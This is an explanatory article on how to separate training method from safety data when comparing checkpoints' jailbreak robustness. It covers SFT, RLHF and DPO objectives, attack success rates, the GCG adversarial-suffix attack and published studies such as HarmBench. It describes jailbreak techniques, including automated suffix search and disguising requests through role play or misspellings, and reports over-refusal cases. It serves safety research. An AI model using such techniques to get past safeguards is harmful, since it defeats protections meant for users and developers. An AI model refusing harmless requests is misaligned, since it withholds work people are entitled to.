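# Separating training method from safety data when comparing the jailbreak robustness of model checkpoints

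## Background: training stages, jailbreaks and confounding

Jailbreak robustness is the degree to which a language model keeps refusing harmful requests when someone rewords or disguises them to get around its training. Researchers usually study it by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at particular points in training. They often report that checkpoints trained on people's preferences between responses resist jailbreaks better, or worse, than checkpoints trained only on example responses. But usually one checkpoint's training also included harmful requests, with suitable replies, that the other's did not, so the comparison alone can't show whether the method or the data caused the difference in robustness.

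### From base model to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

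In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects demonstrations, which are prompts with example responses from people or other models, and trains the base model to reproduce the responses. Preference training usually follows, and includes any method that learns from judgements that one response is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a second network, the reward model, to turn those judgements into a score, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of responses, without a reward model. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a program to check answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and rewards the correct ones.

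Training recipes have become more complex. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe most early chat models followed, went through SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then reward modelling, then reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Lambert reports that by 2026 some developers were training several specialists from one SFT checkpoint, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into a single model. Kimi K3 has nine such specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 have more than ten each. Harmful requests can enter the data at each added stage, so readers can infer less about a checkpoint's safety training from a label like "SFT plus RL" than they could in 2022.

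### Where data enter each formula

The symbols $x$, $y$ and $\theta$ stand for a prompt, a response and the model's weights. The probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over whatever its subscript lists, including the data.

SFT minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

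Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}$ is the set of demonstrations, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The sum covers only the response. Developers leave out the prompt so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) did for Meta's chat models in *Llama 2*. If a demonstration pairs a harmful request with a refusal, this loss makes the refusal more likely. Other replies become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one.

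RLHF needs two formulas. The first trains the reward model, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Each example in the set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives each response a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second. This follows the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability depends only on that difference.

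The second formula trains the language model against that score:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{prompt}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The dot stands for all possible responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT checkpoint. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses from the current model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as the current model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty; Touvron and colleagues used 0.01 for their two smaller chat models and 0.005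 for the larger ones. Without the penalty, training could lead the language model to produce strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

RLHF uses data twice, first as preference pairs to train $r_\phi$ and then as the prompts in $\mathcal{D}_{\text{prompt}}$. The model generates the responses to these prompts during training, so they are on-policy data and not part of a fixed dataset.

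DPO comes out of the same objective by algebra. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solve this for $r$, put the result into the Bradley–Terry model and find that $Z(x)$ cancels, because it depends on the prompt alone and both responses share the prompt. The loss that remains contains no reward model. In its place stands a score that comes from the language model itself, $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when training has made a response likelier than it was under the starting model:

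$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the first step, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both scores are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with the largest updates on pairs where the rejected response still scores higher. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, but the rejected response's probability falls further.

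In this basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while RLHF learns from responses the model generates during training. Switching between them therefore also changes the responses used for training, even if the prompts are identical.

| Step | Data it draws on | What a safety example looks like there |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | demonstrations | a harmful request with a refusal to imitate |
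| RLHF, reward model | preference pairs | a harmful request with a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful answer as the rejected one |
| RLHF, reinforcement learning | prompts, plus the finished reward model | a harmful request alone; the reward model scores whatever reply the language model writes |
| DPO | preference pairs | the same kind of pair that trains a reward model |

None of these formulas has a term for safety. What a checkpoint learns about harmful requests depends on whether its training data include such requests and on the responses or scores paired with them. Safety data here means training examples, preference pairs or prompts whose purpose or effect is to teach a model how to handle harmful requests.

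Llama 2's training used safety data at every stage, which the label "SFT plus RLHF" leaves out, though it is accurate. Touvron and colleagues included a few thousand safe demonstrations in SFT. They also had annotators write prompts meant to elicit unsafe replies and choose the safest of several responses, and they discarded any pair in which the chosen response was unsafe and the other was safe. They trained a separate safety reward model on these judgements and reused the adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning. When a prompt had a safety tag or the safety score fell below 0.15, they used the safety score as the reward instead of the helpfulness score.

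### Jailbreaks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between the developer's intended safety policy and the model's behaviour under hostile inputs. Some jailbreaks disguise the purpose of the request, some use wording found by automatic search, and others change the system's settings instead of the request.

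The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. In notation adapted from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and with one attempt per request, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{P\in D} J\big(L(\tau(P));\,P\big)$$

where $D$ is a set of harmful requests, $P$ is one of them, $\tau$ is the jailbreak that transforms it and $L$ is the system under attack. The judge $J$ returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. It may be a person, another language model or a simple search for phrases typical of refusals. The judge looks at the response alongside the original request $P$, because an answer to some garbled version of the request may be of no use to an attacker.

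A model that refuses everything has a low ASR, so ASR must be reported with a measure of over-refusal. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one. Lambert reproduces a well-known case in which a chat model declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. Touvron and colleagues call this false refusal, and they exclude refusals that have a good reason, such as when a question is about events after the model's training data ends. They tested for it with 210 harmless prompts that look alarming, including a request for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

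One formula serves for refusals of both kinds. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, define the refusal rate of a checkpoint on a set of prompts $B$ as

$$R_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}\{\theta \text{ refuses } x\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the checkpoint refuses the prompt and 0 if it does not. On harmful prompts a developer wants this number high. On harmless ones it is the over-refusal rate, and the developer wants it low. The refusal rate on jailbroken requests need not equal one minus the ASR, since a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful: it may ramble, or miss the point.

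### Confounding, and checkpoints A and B

Suppose a gardener tries a new fertiliser on the tomatoes along a south-facing wall, gives none to the tomatoes behind the shed, and picks twice as much fruit from the wall. Either the fertiliser or the extra sun could explain the difference. Growing ten times as many plants in the same two places would make the gardener more certain that the difference is real, but wouldn't show what caused it. This problem is called confounding, where a second factor varies together with the one under study and could produce the same result by itself. The gardener can avoid it by growing both groups in the same bed or by tossing a coin to decide whether each plant gets fertiliser.

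Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR study with a medical trial that assigns patients to treatments at random. In the trial, 65% of patients on the new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. They are mainly concerned with whether two rates measure the same thing, which they would not if one counted survival after two years and the other after three. Confounding is a separate problem, and measuring both rates perfectly does not remove it.

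Suppose checkpoint A is a base model after SFT, and checkpoint B is the same base model after the same SFT followed by preference training. B's preference data included several thousand harmful prompts that were not in A's training data, most with a refusal as the preferred response. A research team runs the same jailbreaks on both checkpoints, with the same requests and the same reliable judge, and finds an ASR of 60% for A and 25% for B. These results show that B is more robust, but they are not enough to establish the team's conclusion that preference training improves jailbreak robustness. SFT on the same harmful prompts, with the refusals as demonstrations, might also have lowered A's ASR to 25%. B also had more training in total, which is another difference between the two. The opposite mistake is possible too. If a developer adds a round of preference training on purely helpful data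 and robustness drops, people may blame the method when the cause was the lack of safety data in that round.

There are decent reasons to expect the training objective itself to affect jailbreak robustness. SFT gives a model only examples to imitate, while preference training also gives it examples to avoid, so a pair whose rejected response complies with a harmful request directly trains the model not to comply. This applies only if the preference data include harmful requests. If the data consist of cookery questions and Python errors, the rejected responses are clumsy recipes and broken code, and any change in how the model treats dangerous requests must come from generalisation.

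Lambert objects to the same mistake in a common complaint from 2023, that "too much RLHF" made Llama 2 and other chat models refuse requests needlessly. Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training methods, because the balance between caution and usefulness depends on both the methods and the developer's guidelines for the data. Lambert also judges that the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. This is a practitioner's judgment about preference tuning in general, so it is a reason to examine the data first, but it does not establish that data explains differences in jailbreak robustness.

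Someone choosing between A and B as finished products does not need to separate the training method from the safety data. B is the better choice against these attacks, provided its over-refusal is tolerable. Even if preference training in real products nearly always comes with safety data, a developer choosing a training method needs to know the effect of the objective alone, which a comparison of whole recipes, data included, does not isolate.

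RLHF costs more than SFT because it needs a reward model, preference judgements and constant sampling from the model during training. Lambert estimates that data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million kept many open projects away from RLHF in its early years. If a few thousand refusals account for most of B's advantage, a developer could add them to the SFT data for far less. Developers who copy B's method but fill the preference set with ordinary helpfulness comparisons may get none of the protection they expected from the published number.

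The same applies to anyone who has to judge a safety claim, such as a customer, an auditor or a regulator. Touvron and colleagues suggest that thorough RLHF may make a model more robust to jailbreaks. But their recipe also added annotators' adversarial prompts week after week during the RLHF stage, so more RLHF meant more safety data. If a model's documentation credits its robustness to RLHF, that is weak evidence about the same developer's next model unless the documentation also states what harmful requests the training data contained, and at which stage.

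## A published comparison that mixes method and data

Checkpoints A and B are invented, but a well-known published comparison has the same weakness. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reported that open models with preference training resisted automatically optimised attacks, while models with only supervised fine-tuning failed within a few steps. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), kept that finding and added a control experiment in which the gap disappeared. All the models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026, so the study's design now matters more than its rankings.

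### How the study worked

Meade and colleagues started with 13 open models of between 2 and 13 billion parameters. Six fit the description "trained for safety using RLHF or DPO", and the team labelled them "Aligned by Preference Optimization": two sizes each of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, and two releases of Starling, which began at Berkeley. The other seven were Vicuna and Guanaco in two sizes each, Koala, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5. For later experiments, the team also trained several models by SFT alone and grouped them with Vicuna and Koala as "Aligned by Fine-Tuning".

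The description of the preference group requires preference training aimed at safety, so a model whose developers used DPO only to make it more helpful would not qualify. By sorting models this way, the team compared methods and safety data together.

The main attack was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automatic search for a string of tokens, usually nonsense to a human reader, that makes a model more likely to comply when the string follows a harmful request. The search needs access to a model's weights. The team ran it on 25 requests at once, so that a good string, or suffix, had to work on many requests, and repeated every search three times. The measure was the change in ASR:

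$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\big(0,\; \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\big)$$

With 25 requests, each request accounts for four percentage points. Subtracting the rate without the attack removes the harmful responses a model would have given anyway. But if a model already complies with most plain requests, the attack can add few more harmful responses, and the resulting low score can look like robustness.

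The judge was Llama-Guard, a language model that classifies responses as harmful or harmless. The team checked it by hand on 256 responses and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Llama-Guard flags toxic text as harmful even if it doesn't answer the request, so some responses counted as successful attacks may have been useless to an attacker.

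### What the attacks did

In the first experiments, the team optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on all 13 models. The change in ASR was close to zero for all six models in the preference group. Some of the other models did much worse, including Guanaco-7B, Koala and MPT, but OpenChat, which was also outside the preference group, mostly resisted. Two other automatic attacks also transferred poorly to the preference group.

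GPT-3.5-Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that the team also regards as preference-trained, was an exception because suffixes did transfer to it, though they had little effect on GPT-4. Meade and colleagues give these results little weight because OpenAI may have patched its models against the attack, and because outsiders can't see what filters surround them. That is a fair reason to distrust a low ASR on a closed model, but a weaker reason to set aside a high one.

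The team then ran the search directly on the model under attack, for up to 24 hours. After 100 steps, the attack success rate was still zero for Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta, but had risen by at least 40 points for the fine-tuned models. Suffixes that jailbroke the fine-tuned models also worked on harmful requests outside the original 25, including some on quite different subjects.

A result of zero after 100 steps measures how quickly a model breaks, and the searches ran for about 1,730 steps on average. In the full searches, most models in the preference group had low averages, but the runs varied a lot. On Llama2-13B-Chat, the average rise was 4.0 points, but two of the three searches produced no rise, so the third must have worked on three of the 25 requests. The averages therefore somewhat understate the risk from an attacker who can repeat the search and use the best run. The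 gap between the groups is still large, and there is little reason to doubt that these particular models differed under these conditions.

### What else differed between the groups

The table covers the 7-billion-parameter models for which Meade and colleagues describe progress over the first 100 steps. The rates of harmful replies to plain requests come from the preprint and are averages over five sets of requests.

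| Model | Starting model | Training | Where its safety data came from | Harmful replies to plain requests | Rise in ASR after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Llama 2 | SFT, then RLHF | demonstrations, preference pairs and adversarial prompts from annotators | 0.0% | 0 points |
| Starling-7B-beta | OpenChat-3.5 | RLHF | rankings of responses; amount of safety data unknown | 1.0% | 0 points |
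| DistilLlama2-7B | Llama 2 | SFT | replies from Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.2% | 40 or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | Llama 2 | SFT | 2,000 safety demonstrations | 2.1% | 40 or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | Llama 2 | SFT | model-written replies based on a few human guidelines | 4.8% | 40 or more |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 | SFT | users' conversations with other chat models | 12.0% | 40 or more |

Size can't explain this gap, since all six models have about 7 billion parameters. The base model explains little of it, because the four fine-tuned models began from the same Llama 2 weights as Llama2-7B-Chat. Both size and base model vary across the full set of 13. The remaining possible explanations for the gap among these six are the training method, the safety data, and whatever else a large company did differently from a university lab. Meade and colleagues note that several models in the preference group had gone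 through extensive human red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find failures that its developer can train against.

A smaller difference is the system message, an instruction that comes before every conversation. The team ran Llama 2-Chat, Starling and OpenChat with Llama 2's message, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and MPT had more generic ones. This may have widened the gap for some pairs of models, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because Gemma resisted transferred suffixes with no system message at all, and Saferpaca was vulnerable to them even though the team had trained it with Llama 2's message.

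Saferpaca is the clearest case of a model that looks safe but isn't robust. Meade and colleagues made it by training the Llama 2 base model on ordinary instructions mixed with safety demonstrations, following an earlier experiment by other researchers. In the main text they describe the dataset as having a few hundred safety demonstrations, but according to the appendix they used the version with 2,000, alongside 20,000 ordinary instructions. Saferpaca gave harmful replies to only about 2% of plain harmful requests, so a test using only those requests would have missed that it broke under attack, as the other fine-tuned models did. Meade and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful about claiming safety from a small number of demonstrations.

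If safety data account for Llama 2-Chat's robustness, Saferpaca's results imply that 2,000 demonstrations are too few or of the wrong kind. This is plausible, because Meta kept adding adversarial prompts during RLHF. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained by SFT on data like Meta's, which would be the most useful one to see.

DistilLlama2 is the study's best evidence for an effect of method. The team fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on replies written by Llama2-7B-Chat to test whether robustness would carry over. Refusals carried over, in that DistilLlama2 gave harmful replies to fewer plain requests than Starling did, but robustness did not. However, the prompts for those replies came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users, and probably few of them were attacks. Llama2-7B-Chat was trained on adversarial prompts throughout, while DistilLlama2 was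 trained mostly on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers to everyday prompts. The two models therefore had different safety data, even though they shared a base model and responded in a similar style.

### OpenChat and Starling, the closest pair

Starling is OpenChat with a further stage of reinforcement learning, so the two share a base model, a size and most of their training. According to the model card, *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues started from an OpenChat-3.5 release built on Mistral 7B. They trained it with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, using a new reward model and Nectar, a dataset of responses ranked by AI systems instead of people.

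The pair isn't exact, because Meade and colleagues tested an earlier OpenChat release than the one Starling-beta was trained from. OpenChat is also an unusual example of plain SFT. Its model page on Hugging Face (imone, *Update dataset details in model card*, 2023) carries the tag C-RLFT, a fine-tuning method that takes into account the quality of each training example.

On the card, Zhu and colleagues neither count nor describe the harmful prompts that the extra stage added. Nectar's publisher, berkeley-nest, lists 183,000 rows, so if even 1% contained harmful prompts, they would nearly match Saferpaca's 2,000 demonstrations in number. Some details suggest that safety data were present. The title that Zhu and colleagues ask others to cite refers to improving "helpfulness and harmlessness", and they thank Anthropic, among others, for datasets and base models. Anthropic's public preference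 dataset, HH-RLHF, contains harmful requests. But a reader can't estimate the number of harmful prompts from these hints. So even with OpenChat as the baseline, Starling's extra stage changed the method and probably the safety data too.

The evidence that this stage made Starling more robust is also mixed. In the transfer experiments by Meade and colleagues, both OpenChat and Starling resisted the transferred attacks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 models and defences with a standard set of harmful requests and 18 attack methods. The models included a December 2023 release of OpenChat-3.5, described as having no specific safety training, and the first release of Starling, described as having a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. GCG succeeded on 66.3% of requests against OpenChat and 66.0% against Starling. With no attack, the rates were 46.0% and 57.0%.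 Starling had the higher ASR in 15 of the 16 test conditions that cover both models, although the differences were often small.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with results in which Starling gave harmful replies to 1% of plain requests and to none after 100 steps of attack. The two teams used different releases, requests and judges, and Meade and colleagues added the safety-minded system message. Any of these differences could explain part of the disagreement. At the least, Starling's robustness depends on more than whether it had preference training.

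HarmBench also shows why readers need the starting rate to interpret a change in ASR. From plain requests to GCG, ASR rises by 9 points for Starling and about 20 for OpenChat. Starling looks twice as robust by that measure, but only because its starting rate is higher; an attacker would succeed equally often against either model. A high starting rate can't explain the zero for Starling-beta, which gave no harmful replies to the plain version of the requests in the preprint's results.

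### Model families on HarmBench

HarmBench is a large comparison, but it doesn't separate data from method, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that it does. They compared models of different sizes within six families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness. GCG succeeded against the three sizes of Llama 2-Chat at rates of 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5%, and against the two sizes of Vicuna at 65.5% and 67.0%. The differences between families were much larger. They infer from this that "procedures and data used during training are far more important than model size". This conclusion groups procedures with data, and a comparison of finished models can't separate their effects.

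Two individual models in HarmBench are more informative. Zephyr 7B is a Mistral model trained with SFT and then DPO. Its developers used DPO to make it more helpful and didn't train it to avoid harmful output. It therefore has preference training without the safety aim, the combination that Meade and colleagues' selection rule leaves out. Zephyr complied with about 66% of plain harmful requests, the highest rate of any text model in the comparison, and GCG raised this to 69.5%. The comparison has no matched model without DPO, so Zephyr's result can't measure the effect of DPO. But it is strong evidence that preference training doesn't produce robustness by itself.

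The result for the other model supports the opposite conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues trained a Mistral base model with their own defence, R2D2, which uses neither preference pairs nor a reward model. Throughout training, they ran GCG against the model and trained it to refuse the attacked requests and to make the compliant answer less likely, while ordinary SFT kept it useful. GCG then succeeded only 5.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for Llama 2 7B Chat. A model can therefore resist this attack without any preference training in the usual sense.

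It would be premature to credit R2D2's data alone, though, because its training changed both the data and the objective. It added fresh attacks, which ordinary SFT data lack, and a loss that lowers the probability of the harmful answer, much as DPO does for a rejected response. The protection was also narrow, since two attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 48.0% and 60.8% of the time.

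### The control with one dataset

One comparison in the journal article by Meade and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They trained a small base model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, on HH-RLHF, once by SFT and once by DPO. The two checkpoints therefore share a developer, base model, size and dataset, and the dataset includes harmful requests.

The gap disappeared. The DPO checkpoint broke as fast as the fine-tuned models, and its average rise in attack success rate was similar to that of its SFT counterpart.

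Meade and colleagues suggest that this "could be an artifact of insufficient model scale or training data", which may have kept DPO from working properly. This suspicion is reasonable, because a model of 1.3 billion parameters may be too small to learn what disguised and plain versions of a request have in common, whatever the training objective. They also concede that data and scale may matter apart from the method, and say they mean only to comment on the lack of robustness in fine-tuned models. Their evidence supports this more modest claim much better than it supports the contrast between two groups in their abstract. It shows that the SFT recipes they tested, with the data those recipes contained, did not produce robust models.

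The gap may instead have vanished because the team held the safety data fixed in the control. If so, the larger preference-trained models were robust because of the harmful prompts and red-teaming that came with their preference training, and two checkpoints that learn from the same harmful prompts should be about equally easy to attack, as they were in the control.

Some of the study's other results suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. Gemma-2B, which isn't much larger than the control model, resisted transferred suffixes like the rest of the preference group. So a small model can have some robustness, although resisting a suffix from another model is easier than resisting one optimised against its own weights. HarmBench found no effect of size, but that finding is less relevant here because its smallest models had 7 billion parameters. Too little training data is still a possible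 explanation, but it complicates both readings, because it could mean too few examples for DPO to work or too few harmful requests for any method to work.

The control refutes the general claim that preference training makes models robust whatever their size and data, because the DPO checkpoint resisted jailbreaks no better than its matched counterpart. Learning from rejected responses, as DPO does, gave this model no visible protection.

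The control doesn't show that the training objective never matters. Both checkpoints broke quickly, and an attack that overwhelms two models can hide a real difference between them. A modest difference would also be hard to see with only 25 requests and three searches per model. Finally, the control used DPO, whereas Llama 2-Chat and Starling were trained with reinforcement learning. If the on-policy data in reinforcement learning make a model robust, this experiment would not have detected that effect.

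Training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one by SFT and one by DPO, would help distinguish the two readings. The gap between the copies should return if the 1.3B model was too small, and stay small if safety data caused the original gap. Meade and colleagues didn't train such a pair, and they leave it to future work to determine which factors, such as data or training procedure, made the preference group so robust.

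## Finding the safety data in each checkpoint

A checkpoint keeps much of what it learned at earlier stages, so an audit of its safety data has to cover every stage from pretraining to its last update. For each stage, the auditor needs to know how many harmful requests the data contained, what reply or score was paired with each, and how many times the model trained on them. Llama 2-Chat (2023) is a useful model to practice on because Meta used safety data in almost every stage of its training and described most of it.

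### Pretraining and its final phase

Pretraining text can affect safety even if it contains no refusals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only the text about AI systems. They then gave each base model scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The version trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned choice 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, at about 1% of the training tokens, cut this to 9%, while filtering out most text about AI cut it only to 31%. The version with the added documents still picked the misaligned choice least often after all four went through the same SFT and DPO.

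The scenarios concern deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks. But it is a good reason not to treat two checkpoints with the same SFT data but different base models as matched.

The final phase of pretraining, often called midtraining, deserves the closest look because it is short and developers choose its data carefully. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only in this phase. OLMo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, which deliberately includes instruction data and records of step-by-step reasoning. In a mix like this, an auditor should list the synthetic and instruction datasets, search them for refusals, and count those in tokens, because documents vary so much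 in length. Safety data in midtraining is easy to miss because people call the resulting checkpoint a base model, which suggests that it has not yet been taught to refuse anything.

How developers filter the pretraining data also matters. Touvron and colleagues did not remove toxic text from Llama 2's pretraining data, where a classifier rated about 0.2% of documents as probably toxic. They report that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. The same safety data could therefore have a larger effect on one base model than on another.

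### SFT mixtures and copied chats

For SFT, the count starts with the datasets that the developer labels as safety data. Llama 2-Chat had 27,540 purpose-written demonstrations in all, so "a few thousand" safety demonstrations would be roughly a tenth or more. Their style also matters. Touvron and colleagues had annotators disguise harmful requests with role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English, all of which are common in jailbreaks. Llama 2-Chat was therefore trained on disguises that would be new to a model trained only on plain harmful requests.

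Dataset labels are only a rough guide to content. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) took 110,983 of its 939,344 SFT prompts (11.8%) from three safety sets, CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. CoCoNot includes unsafe requests, but also requests that a model should decline or question for other reasons, such as being incomplete or treating the model as a person. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced WildGuardMix as training data for a moderation classifier. Its training split has 86,759 items, including 48,783 prompts without responses. The prompts range from harmless to harmful, and the responses include refusals and compliance. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o write new responses where the originals came from weaker models, so an auditor has to read the rows in the finished mixture rather than the source dataset.

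Safety examples are harder to count in chats copied from another assistant, because they aren't labeled. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. ChatGPT refused many harmful requests, and any refusals that users shared became examples for Vicuna to imitate. These copied refusals are the most likely reason Vicuna-7B gave harmful replies to only 12% of plain harmful requests in tests by Meade and colleagues. Outsiders can't count them because Vicuna's developers never released their exact dataset. Lambert and colleagues note that later work mostly used a community reconstruction, which has "unfiltered" in its name. Two models "trained on ShareGPT" may therefore have learned from quite different numbers of refusals.

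Tülu 3 offers a better measurement of the same problem. Its largest general chat source is WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with OpenAI's models. Lambert and colleagues filtered out training prompts that overlapped with their safety tests, which removed 5.4% of the rows in WildChat's GPT-4 portion, compared with 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix. The general chat data therefore overlapped more with the safety tests than those two safety datasets did. Other harmful requests, worded differently from the tests, probably stayed in. That may partly explain why a model trained without the three safety sets still scored 74.7 on the team's safety average, compared with 93.1 with them.

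Responses written by another model can include that model's refusals. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older completions in their Instruct mixture with ones from GPT-4.1, and used DeepSeek R1 to generate the chat and safety responses for their reasoning model. Auditors should therefore sample the rows labelled as general chat as well as the safety rows.

### Preference pairs and reward models

With preference data, the auditor has to read both responses, because a harmful prompt in a "harmlessness" set does not guarantee that the preferred response is a good refusal. In Meta's safety comparisons, the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of pairs. Both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in the remaining 35%, where the annotator could only choose the less bad response.

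A reward model or DPO can still learn from a pair of unsafe answers, since one may be milder than the other. SFT on the preferred responses would teach the model to give unsafe answers. In a matched comparison that runs DPO on the pairs and SFT on their preferred responses, SFT could therefore do worse because its demonstrations were unsafe. The preferred responses in HH-RLHF, the dataset Meade and colleagues used for their control, need to be checked for safety before anyone draws conclusions about SFT from them.

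Preference labels are noisy when the two responses are close in quality. Meta's safety reward model matched the annotators' preference on 94.3% of safety pairs when they rated one response significantly better. When they saw a negligible difference or were unsure, it matched on only 55.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A count of safety pairs should therefore separate pairs with a clear difference from near ties.

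The rule for choosing the preferred response also matters. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated responses on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. A full answer to a harmful request could beat a refusal on at least the first two. Many OLMo 3 pairs used no judge and instead took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B. If the small model refused a harmful request and the large one complied, training on the pair would push the model toward compliance.

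In RLHF, safety data can also influence the language model indirectly, through the reward model's training data. Touvron and colleagues trained the safety reward model on Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, plus 10% helpfulness data. But they also trained the helpfulness reward model on safety comparisons, so switching off the safety reward model would not have removed safety preferences from RLHF. If a team uses someone else's reward model, the audit has to cover the data behind it, even if the team's own prompts are unrelated to safety.

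### Reinforcement-learning prompts and removed safety prompts

Reinforcement-learning data may contain only prompts, in which case a search for refusals will find nothing. The auditor should classify the prompts and then find out what reward a refusal would earn on the harmful ones.

A model labeled "RLHF" may also have been trained partly by imitation. Meta used only rejection sampling for the first four of Llama 2-Chat's five RLHF versions. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on it. Meta also trained the smaller chat models on the large model's selected answers, so part of the "preference training" of Llama2-7B-Chat, one of the robust models in the comparison by Meade and colleagues, was imitation of a larger model's best answers. Meta also used findings from red-teaming exercises, which involved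 more than 350 people, in fine-tuning and reward-model training.

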